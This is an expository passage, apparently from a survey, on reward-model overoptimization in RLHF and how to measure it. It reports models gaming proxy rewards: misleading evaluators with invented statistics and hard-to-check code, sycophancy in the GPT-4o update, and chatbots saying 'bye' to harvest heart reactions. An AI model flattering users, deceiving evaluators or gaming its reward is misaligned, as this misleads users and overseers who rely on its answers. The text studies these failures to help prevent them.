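Bai and colleagues also found that reward models became less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. They give three reasons:

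- Telling two sophisticated replies apart may take more ability than telling a good one from a bad one.
- The training data contain few replies of very high quality.
- Two replies that both score highly tend to have similar scores, so they are harder to rank.

The third cause is range restriction, whereas the first two are real weaknesses in the region tuning moves towards. A developer could tell them apart by comparing pairs with the same score gap. If people choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time when the gap is one point among ordinary replies, but only 60% of the time when it is one point among excellent ones, range restriction cannot be the cause of the drop.

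An early version of the assistant responded to anything remotely sensitive in the same exaggerated way, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The problem came from a lack of top-quality examples. In the conversations about harm, crowdworkers had picked the worse reply and continued from it, so beyond the first turn the data contained hardly any thoughtful responses to harmful requests, and a plain refusal was enough to get a very high score from the reward model.

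The policy's scores on harmful requests had reached the upper tail of the scores in the training data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the normal range. A single average score would not have shown this imbalance. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimized harmlessness and probably underoptimized helpfulness, and they partly fixed this by tuning on a larger share of ordinary requests.

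### Why reward rises with the square root of KL

During much of the tuning, the policy's average score rose roughly in proportion to √KL. Bai and colleagues explain this with a series expansion. Suppose tuning changes the probability of each answer slightly, from π₀(y) to

π(y) = π₀(y) [1 + εh(y)],

where h says which answers become more or less likely and averages zero under the reference policy, and ε is the size of the change. To leading order,

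gain in score = ε E₀[h r],

KL = ε² E₀[h²] / 2,

where E₀ is an average over the reference policy's answers. Doubling ε doubles the gain and quadruples the KL divergence, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

The KL divergence is zero at the reference policy and positive everywhere else, so it starts out flat and has no term proportional to ε. The score does have such a term, because the reference policy has not yet been optimized for it and some small change will almost always improve it.

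Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight line that most of their tuning involved only small changes in this sense. That inference is less secure than the derivation, because a straight line is also compatible with large changes. If scores are normally distributed, the gain is exactly proportional to √KL under any amount of exponential reweighting. At a drift of 25 nats, the tuned policy's typical answer is about 70 billion times as likely as it was under the reference policy, which is a large change to the probability of a whole answer. The change could still be small at each token, since 25 nats spread over 128 tokens is only 0.2 nats per token.

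They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward available at a given KL divergence. Mroueh's later bound, σ√(2 KL), has this form when the reward is sub-Gaussian.

The line, however, describes the proxy reward. If people's ratings correlate with that score, they should also rise in proportion to √KL at first, but they can start to fall while the score stays on the line. Gao and colleagues needed an extra term to describe that bend in their gold scores.

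### Predicted and actual preferences

Bai and colleagues saved copies of the policy at various stages of tuning to see how people judged them. Crowdworkers talked with two copies at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where a lead of 174 points means winning about 73% of the time. A one-point lead in reward model score predicts the same win rate, so the two scales can be compared.

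Crowdworkers found that the assistant improved substantially during tuning, but much less than the reward model had predicted. Overoptimization is one possible reason for the gap, and the researchers looked into two others.

The first was that the conversations differed. The predicted improvement was based on single replies that the policy wrote at the end of conversations produced by other models. In the live tests, the copies being compared wrote every reply, so the conversations soon looked different. The second was that score differences may not add up. If A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than C, the scores predict that people will choose A over C 98% of the time. The true figure could be lower even if people choose A over B, and B over C, 88% of the time, as the 2-point gaps predict.

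To separate these effects, the researchers first scored the actual conversations from the live tests, which accounted for a substantial part of the gap between the predicted and actual results. They then counted only which reply the reward model scored higher, not by how much, and this made little further difference. The remaining gap came from real disagreement, as the reward model chose the more heavily tuned copy's reply more often than people did.

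Part of the apparent overoptimization therefore came from testing the policy on different conversations, which is the prompt factor in Tang and colleagues' analysis. A stronger KL penalty would not have reduced this part.

### Fresh comparisons from the newest policy

As a remedy, Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers talk to the best current policy, added their choices to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. Tuning tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

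The new comparisons were harder for a reward model to predict. The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, was right on 74% of test comparisons from the original assistant, 70% of those from best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16) and 67% of those from the newest policies.

To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, the researchers trained two reward models on equal numbers of comparisons, one on about 44,000 from the original assistant and the other on about 15,000 from each of the three sources. They then tuned a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy tuned against the reward model trained on mixed data.

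This is good evidence that comparisons of better answers are more useful than further comparisons of ordinary ones. The experiment does not isolate the benefit of on-policy data, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n. The crowdworkers also changed over the course of the project and probably became better at the task, so the later labels may have been more accurate. The experiment measured which policy people preferred, not whether the new reward model's predictions were closer to their choices. In experiments with a gold model, where the judge never changes, Wolf and colleagues also found that fresh answers help.

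### When the raters are wrong

Every check so far takes people's choices as the standard, but people can be wrong about an answer. Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. On one set of test questions, their reward model made three confident errors, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers gave the total number of US presidential electors as 270, when it is 538.

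In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning makes such mistakes more common, using two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. A panel without time limits had already determined the right answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, 34 on average.

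The policies had about 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, the researchers tuned one policy against a reward model trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments, and another against one trained on general chatbot comparisons. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually judge a program by trying a couple of simple inputs, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

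They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had 3 minutes per reading question and 10 minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an answer came from the tuned or the untuned model. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct:

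| Task and reward used in tuning | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. False positives rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading and 18.3 for programming (the paper's summary writes these as percentages), which means evaluators accepted about 60% more wrong answers than before. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two options, which is worse than guessing.

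The increase is not due to easier or harder questions, because Wen and colleagues calculated false positives only on questions that both models got wrong. Evaluators also did not try less hard. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions for both models, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs (558 seconds against 540).

The models tuned for reading comprehension backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations, and argued consistently where the untuned model tended to contradict itself. The tuned programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untuned model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

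Models tuned directly on correctness did become more accurate, and their false positive rate rose far less than it had before. The earlier, larger rise therefore appears to be due to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself.

### Why comparing scores with ratings would miss this

Suppose a reward model predicted every evaluator's verdict perfectly. After tuning, its score would rise, evaluators would approve more answers, and the predicted improvement would match the observed one. A developer who compared the two, as Stiennon and colleagues and Bai and colleagues did, would conclude that the reward model was reliable. But the comparison would miss errors that arise when evaluators' quick labels differ from their considered judgement, because both the reward model and the test rely on those labels.

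The programming experiment came close to this situation. The simple reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two evaluators. The verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49. Passing two easy tests therefore matched the evaluators' verdicts more closely than passing all the tests did.

More ratings of the same kind would not help, because they would repeat the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues could see the problem only because they had an answer key, which developers lack for most of the requests they score with reward models.

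Time pressure probably made the effect larger. A passage of 5,000 tokens is nearly 4,000 words, which most people could not read in three minutes, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The researchers did not vary the time limit, and evaluators with more time might have caught many of the invented statistics. But people who rate chatbot answers often spend only a minute or so. The task-specific reward model had also learned from careful labels by evaluators with no time limit, and the tuned policy still misled hurried evaluators later.

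### Forecasting human ratings before tuning

Developers could collect fewer new ratings during tuning if they could predict people's preferences at each stage from ratings collected beforehand. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, propose a way to do this for very gentle optimization. Their method requires a few hundred texts, each rated by at least two people, and the proxy's score for every text.

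They consider the usual exponential reweighting towards high scores. If d is the KL divergence in nats, the average human rating rises by approximately

A√d + Bd.

The first coefficient is A = √2 ρσ, where ρ is the correlation between score and human rating and σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. This term alone is the formula for the Gaussian case. The second coefficient corrects for the fact that real scores and ratings are not Gaussian:

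B = E[JZ²] − (2/3) E[JZ] E[Z³],

where J is a text's rating minus the average rating, and Z is its score in standard deviations from the average score. The first part of B is negative if texts with unusually high or low scores tend to have below-average ratings. The second part adjusts for lopsided scores. A negative B means that the benefit of optimization is starting to level off.

The earlier example with a good, a fair and a bad answer shows how far such a forecast can reach. There A is 0.194 and B is −0.008:

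| KL (nats) | Forecast change in quality | Actual change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| 0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| 0.70 | +0.16 | +0.11 |
| 2.30 | +0.28 | −0.19 |

The forecast is accurate at first and then misses the decline completely. The bad answer makes up only 2% of the reference policy's output, so it has little influence on A and B. Choi and colleagues state that a negative B does not predict a collapse. They tested their method mainly up to 0.10 nats, and up to 0.20 on summaries.

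The experiments used existing collections of human ratings for summaries, translations and stories. In most tests, one person's rating served as the proxy and the other people's ratings as the true reward. A and B were estimated from 30% of the texts and used to predict the effect of reweighting the other 70%. For summaries, reweighting to 0.10 nats raised the average rating by 0.215 points. The prediction was off by 0.017 points on average, compared with 0.031 without B. With GPT-4o's scores as the proxy, the gain was 0.068 points and the average error was 0.012. Including B also reduced the error by 27% when the proxy was an open reward model.

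Human ratings can therefore predict the start of the curve, but even 0.20 nats is very little optimization. Choosing the better of two answers amounts to about 0.19 nats, and Stiennon and colleagues' main policies had drifted 14 to 18 nats from the reference model. Reweighting existing texts also cannot produce the kinds of answer that a policy learns to write during tuning.

Choi and colleagues trained one policy with direct preference optimization, but they scored it with a second reward model rather than with human judges. The policy achieved about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same drift from the reference model. The forecast was off from the actual gain by 0.017 on average, hardly better than the 0.021 error from predicting no gain.

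The method also needs ratings of individual texts, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons, usually with one label per pair. The extra work is modest, since a second rating for each of 300 texts takes 300 more judgements. But if most raters would accept an invented statistic, the resulting rise in approval appears in the forecast as an improvement.

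## Measurements of reward models: what benchmark accuracy says about reliability during tuning

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, before tuning anything with it. This test takes little compute because it doesn't involve a policy. But it may be a poor predictor of the reward model's reliability during tuning, which depends on the answers the policy gives.

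### How a benchmark works

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark, measures how often a reward model scores the chosen answer to a prompt above the rejected one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots. Five of its six areas are factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the result also depends on whether the gap in score between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones.

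Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the original, and the best reached 84.1%. The labels mostly record whether an answer is correct rather than which answer people prefer. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate. Programs checked whether answers followed precise instructions, and the researchers verified the mathematics by hand.

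The answers came from 20 different models, and the researchers made some of them wrong on purpose, for example by telling models to insert subtle factual errors or to answer a slightly different question. A competent policy rarely answers the wrong question. During tuning, the reward model mostly compares fluent, relevant answers from the same policy, and later it compares kinds of answer that no model was producing when the researchers compiled the benchmark.

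### From benchmark to tuned policy

Malik and colleagues tested how well the benchmark predicts a reward model's ability to pick good answers. A chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, including school mathematics and programming, and each of 113 reward models picked the one it rated highest. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. This is strong evidence that the benchmark predicts performance under light optimization, since best-of-16 selection drifts at most 1.84 nats from the reference policy.

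They also tuned the same chatbot with PPO against 17 reward models and tested it on nine tasks, where it had averaged 54.1 before tuning. These are five of the 17 (the last two columns average different sets of tasks):

| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
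| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark scores could be used to identify the very bad reward models, but not to choose among the rest for PPO. The first two reward models differ by 18 points on the benchmark but led to equally good policies. The last one had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and gave the best results in best-of-16, yet PPO against it barely improved the policy. Excluding the three reward models trained on flipped labels, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7.

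Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to two kinds of mismatch. In one, the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in tuning, as happened when it was trained on the Skywork data alone. In the other, which had the stronger effect, the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. These lineages are still closely related, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct are both further-trained versions of the same Llama base model and share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The researchers left out reward models with other tokenizers because combining them with the policy is complicated, so the experiment does not show what happens with unrelated model families.

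The reason for the lineage effect is unclear. The Llama-based reward model picked well among 16 of the starting policy's answers, so the trouble probably arose as the policy changed. Reward models also inherit different values from different base models, and Malik and colleagues found that they slightly favour text from their own base model. But only three of the 17 reward models were Llama-based, and all 17 experiments used the same starting policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than download the reward model.

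Malik and colleagues found that four other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and RLHF results among top reward models.

### Reward variance

Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning, partly because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied these distances using reward variance, the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score. The variance is low if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce.

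Suppose a policy gives a right answer half the time and a wrong one half the time, and produces gibberish once in a million answers. Two reward models score the answers as follows:

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Reward variance | 0.0001 | 1 |

Reward model 1 is perfectly accurate, but it uses almost its whole range of scores to separate gibberish from sensible text. Reward model 2 mistakenly ranks gibberish above the wrong answer, but this hardly matters because the policy almost never produces gibberish.

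In the simplest version of reinforcement learning, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times how far its score is above the average. The right answer scores 0.02 points higher than the wrong one under reward model 1 and 2 points higher under reward model 2, so without a KL penalty the policy learns 100 times more slowly from reward model 1, even though it is the more accurate model. With a KL penalty, more training would not make up the difference. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the right answer 55% of the time under reward model 1 and practically always under reward model 2. Best-of-n works equally well with both, because both rank the right answer first.

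Razin and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any language model, the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

This applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. They also prove, for the simple kind of policy just described, that tuning with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than tuning with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The second model only has to give a very high score to one good answer that the policy already produces sometimes.

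Multiplying all the scores by 100 would raise the variance, but it would also amplify the noise in the estimated direction of improvement, because training estimates that direction from a limited sample of answers. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the pattern of results.

### Accuracy and variance in experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a gold reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between answers from UltraFeedback. A sixth had the same ranking as the true reward but with the scores squeezed together. They put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the variance:

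| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

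Tuning on the reward model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than tuning on less accurate ones. Early in training, tuning on one of the proxies worked better than tuning on the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. The negative correlations are due in large part to the sixth reward model, which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Six models are also too few for precise correlations.

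These results concern the speed of improvement more than its reliability. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner when the policy was trained on a proxy than when it was trained on the true reward, and with a proxy it could fall. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically drifted less to reach a given true reward. Reward models that did well on UltraFeedback answers but poorly on the policy's own answers tended to cause reward hacking, and a developer who looked only at the last column would have chosen one of these.

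The researchers also tuned several policies against four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy, and high variance speeds up learning whether or not the scores are right. It produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

Some reward model errors can help tuning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, consider a policy that often gives a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.8 and very rarely the best one, with a reward of 1, while all its other answers have a reward of −1. Tuned on the true reward, the policy first concentrates on the mediocre answer and can get stuck there for a long time. A reward model that wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1 leads the policy to the best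 answer sooner.

They therefore tried a version of accuracy that ignores a ranking error if all the rejected answers score below the policy's average, since tuning is unlikely to make such answers common. Across 13 reward models and four policies, this version usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But no version's correlation with that gain reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to answers the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help.

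### Equal scores, different outcomes

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Qwen3-14B scored 87.9% on RewardBench 2 and RRM-32B scored 88.5%, and their scores were within a point of each other on two other benchmarks. The researchers then tuned the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on general, science, programming and instruction-following tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. As underspecification predicts, judges with nearly equal accuracy on the test data diverged on the answers that tuning produced.

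The judges' written reasons did differ. RRM-32B's explanations missed the reason one answer was better in 36.7% of the RewardBench 2 pairs it judged correctly, for example by praising a bulleted list when the real difference was empathy. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 20.1%. Lai and colleagues conclude that the policy learned to exploit these superficial cues. Two judges are too few to establish this. The percentages also depend on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the judges' explanations matched them.

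*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that benchmark scores roughly tracked reward model quality, but that vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more for the tuned policy. A policy tuned with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

### A reward that stayed close to the truth

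Tuning does not always make a reward less reliable. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, compared a learned reward with the truth on every answer that the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, gave to mathematics problems during training. The reward came from a separate model of about 26 billion parameters, which estimated the probability that the final answer was correct without seeing the solution. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated this model once, on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and left it unchanged.

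Training ran for 100 steps of 256 answers each. All 25,600 answers were checked against an answer key, but the results were not used in training. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the share of correct answers throughout. The reward was therefore slightly too low, but because the gap barely changed, nearly all of the rise in reward reflected real improvement.

Errors can cancel out in an average, so they also sorted the answers into ten groups by reward and compared each group's average reward with its share of correct answers. The average difference, known as the expected calibration error, was 0.074. It was 0.141 for an ordinary language model judge of about the same size, though that judge's average gap did not grow steadily either.

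On a separate set of 500 problems, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for a policy trained on the answer key and 72.8% for one trained on random rewards. Its answers grew by about a quarter, but answers grew just as much with the answer key, so the extra length was probably useful reasoning rather than a sign that the policy was exploiting a bias towards length.

In a second run, they trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed. The judge assigned answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers that it accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the overconfidence seems to come from the harder prompts rather than from drift. Tang and colleagues distinguished this prompt factor from the answer factor, and a KL penalty would not remove it.

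The experiment shows that a learned reward can stay reliable through a short tuning run, but it is a favourable case:

- The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and a larger policy might find errors that this one could not.
- Each reward had a single run of 100 steps. Bai and colleagues saw their two reward models diverge only after about 150,000 samples, roughly six times as many.
- Agnihotri and Kapoor do not report the KL divergence, so it is unclear how far the policy moved from the reference model.
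- Every question had a known answer. The judge estimated correctness and had not trained on human preferences, which are harder to define and to check.
- The judge is their own company's product.

### What to measure during tuning

Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so a developer has to collect new human comparisons at several points during tuning. At each point, three measurements on the policy's current answers are useful.

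The first is on-policy accuracy, the share of pairs from the current policy that the reward model ranks as people do. Accuracy on the starting policy's answers is not a good enough substitute. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models and used each in turn as the true reward for the others. When they tested accuracy on the starting policy's answers instead of benchmark answers, its correlation with the tuned policy's results rose from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but fell from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the preferred answers ranked near the top by true reward, because tuning moves the policy toward such answers.

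The second is calibration, which helps to tell whether a fall in accuracy is only range restriction or a real loss of reliability.

Neither measurement detects an error that raises all of the policy's scores equally, so the third is the gap between predicted and actual improvement over the reference policy. The predicted win rate is the average of σ(score difference) over pairs of answers, one from each policy. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

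| KL divergence (nats) | Predicted win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 66% |
| 5 | 80% | 72% |
| 10 | 90% | 65% |

At 5 nats the score overstates the improvement, but the policy is still getting better. By 10 nats the policy has become worse, and the developer should return to the earlier version. With 1,000 comparisons per row, the fall from 72% to 65% is unlikely to be due to chance.

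Plotting the gap against KL divergence instead of training steps lets developers compare runs that drift at different speeds, but it doesn't let them compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Developers should also separate the results by type of prompt. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, the same judge was too cautious on ordinary problems and overconfident on hard ones, so an average over both could have made it look almost perfectly calibrated.

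## Reports from deployed systems

Companies usually change several things at once when they update a product, so a company's account of a failure can show that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, but rarely what caused it. The evidence is stronger when the company has tested different versions on randomly chosen users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

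OpenAI tunes its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It noted that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

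The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy. It also did well in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

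The A/B test was a weak safeguard against this error because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If a policy learns to get more approval by flattering users, both its reward and its test result improve. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments were misled in a similar way.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had recognised a problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, add a trial phase for volunteers, and block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

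The episode shows that momentary approval is a poor proxy for what people want from an adviser, but not that the policy had drifted too far. OpenAI published no curve of answer quality against KL divergence, and a changed reward can produce flattery without any extra drift. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the reference policy is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one. The old reward scores the honest answer one point higher. The developer then adds a feedback signal that scores the flattering answer four points higher. At half weight, this signal puts the flattering answer one point ahead overall. At β = 1, the optimal policy is honest 73% of the time under the old reward and flattering 73% of the time under the new one, yet both policies have drifted 0.11 nats from the reference. To separate the effect of the changed reward from that of drift, OpenAI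 would have had to tune policies on both rewards to several matched KL divergences and ask people to compare them at each one.

### Heart reactions at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a similar change under better conditions in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about one answer in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts. Across ten earlier chatbots, none of them tuned for hearts, the reward model's average score for each chatbot correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave that chatbot hearts.

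They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter policy, varying the weight on hearts and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
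| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one in the training data. The policy with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both policies tuned for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

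The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would increase, so a developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen the last version. The main fault was treating a heart as a sign of a good answer. As with GPT-4o, the versions differed in reward and may also have differed in drift, so the experiment does not separate the effects of the two. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether users come back, can be much harder to predict from individual answers, which is relevant to OpenAI's plan to rely on long-term satisfaction.

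### A score that rose while engagement fell

In another Meta product, the reward model's score and users' behaviour diverged. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company wanted more engagement, which it measured by breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much the active users did). Nobody can calculate engagement for a single answer, so the researchers tuned the policy mainly on a reward model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging answer.

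Before releasing each version, the developers measured how often their reward models scored its answers above the previous version's. A reward model trained on user traffic favored version 12 in 70.7% of comparisons, while successful versions had scored 50–65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations favored it in only 43.7%. In a week-long A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The policy had also begun to use far more emojis.

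Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted the reward model. Bai and colleagues had used diverging scores from two reward models as a warning sign, and here real users' behaviour supported the warning. Nie and colleagues now try to keep the predicted win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again.

That recovery is only modest evidence for the limit. It rests on one failure, and the researchers also changed their annotation guidelines and training data after version 12. Version 12 was also compared against a high baseline, because version 11 had just raised depth by 18.2%. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people may chat for longer without being better off.

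In the same work, a reward model trained on comparisons up to September 2024 ranked 60.8% of that month's live-chat comparisons correctly, but its accuracy fell to about chance over the next three months (50.3% in October, 50.0% in November and 51.3% in December). After retraining on data that included December's comparisons, it ranked 66.9% of them correctly. The characters, users and topics may also have changed, so policy drift is not the only possible cause.

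Fresh prompts also helped, raising depth by 10.6% in another A/B test. The researchers tuned two copies of one model, one with prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other with older prompts.

### Goblins

A small, unintended preference in a reward can also outlast the training run in which it arose. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage this personality scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

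The reward applied only to answers with the Nerdy personality, but during training the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced the habit. A KL penalty does not protect against a habit acquired this way, because once the next reference policy has learned the habit from those examples, keeping it adds nothing to the measured drift.

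OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company instructed its coding agent, Codex, to avoid creature words.

### DeepSeek-R1's preference reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek limited its use of learned reward models when it trained the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, programming and logic, it rewarded answers that passed an automated check, such as a comparison with the known result or a set of software tests. The company said it did this because it had observed policies exploiting learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining those models takes a lot of computation and complicates the training process.

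No program can check most other requests, so DeepSeek used one learned reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier language model, DeepSeek-V3, had compared in place of human judges. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. DeepSeek also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. These steps reduce biases towards length and position, but the reward model can still inherit DeepSeek-V3's other biases.

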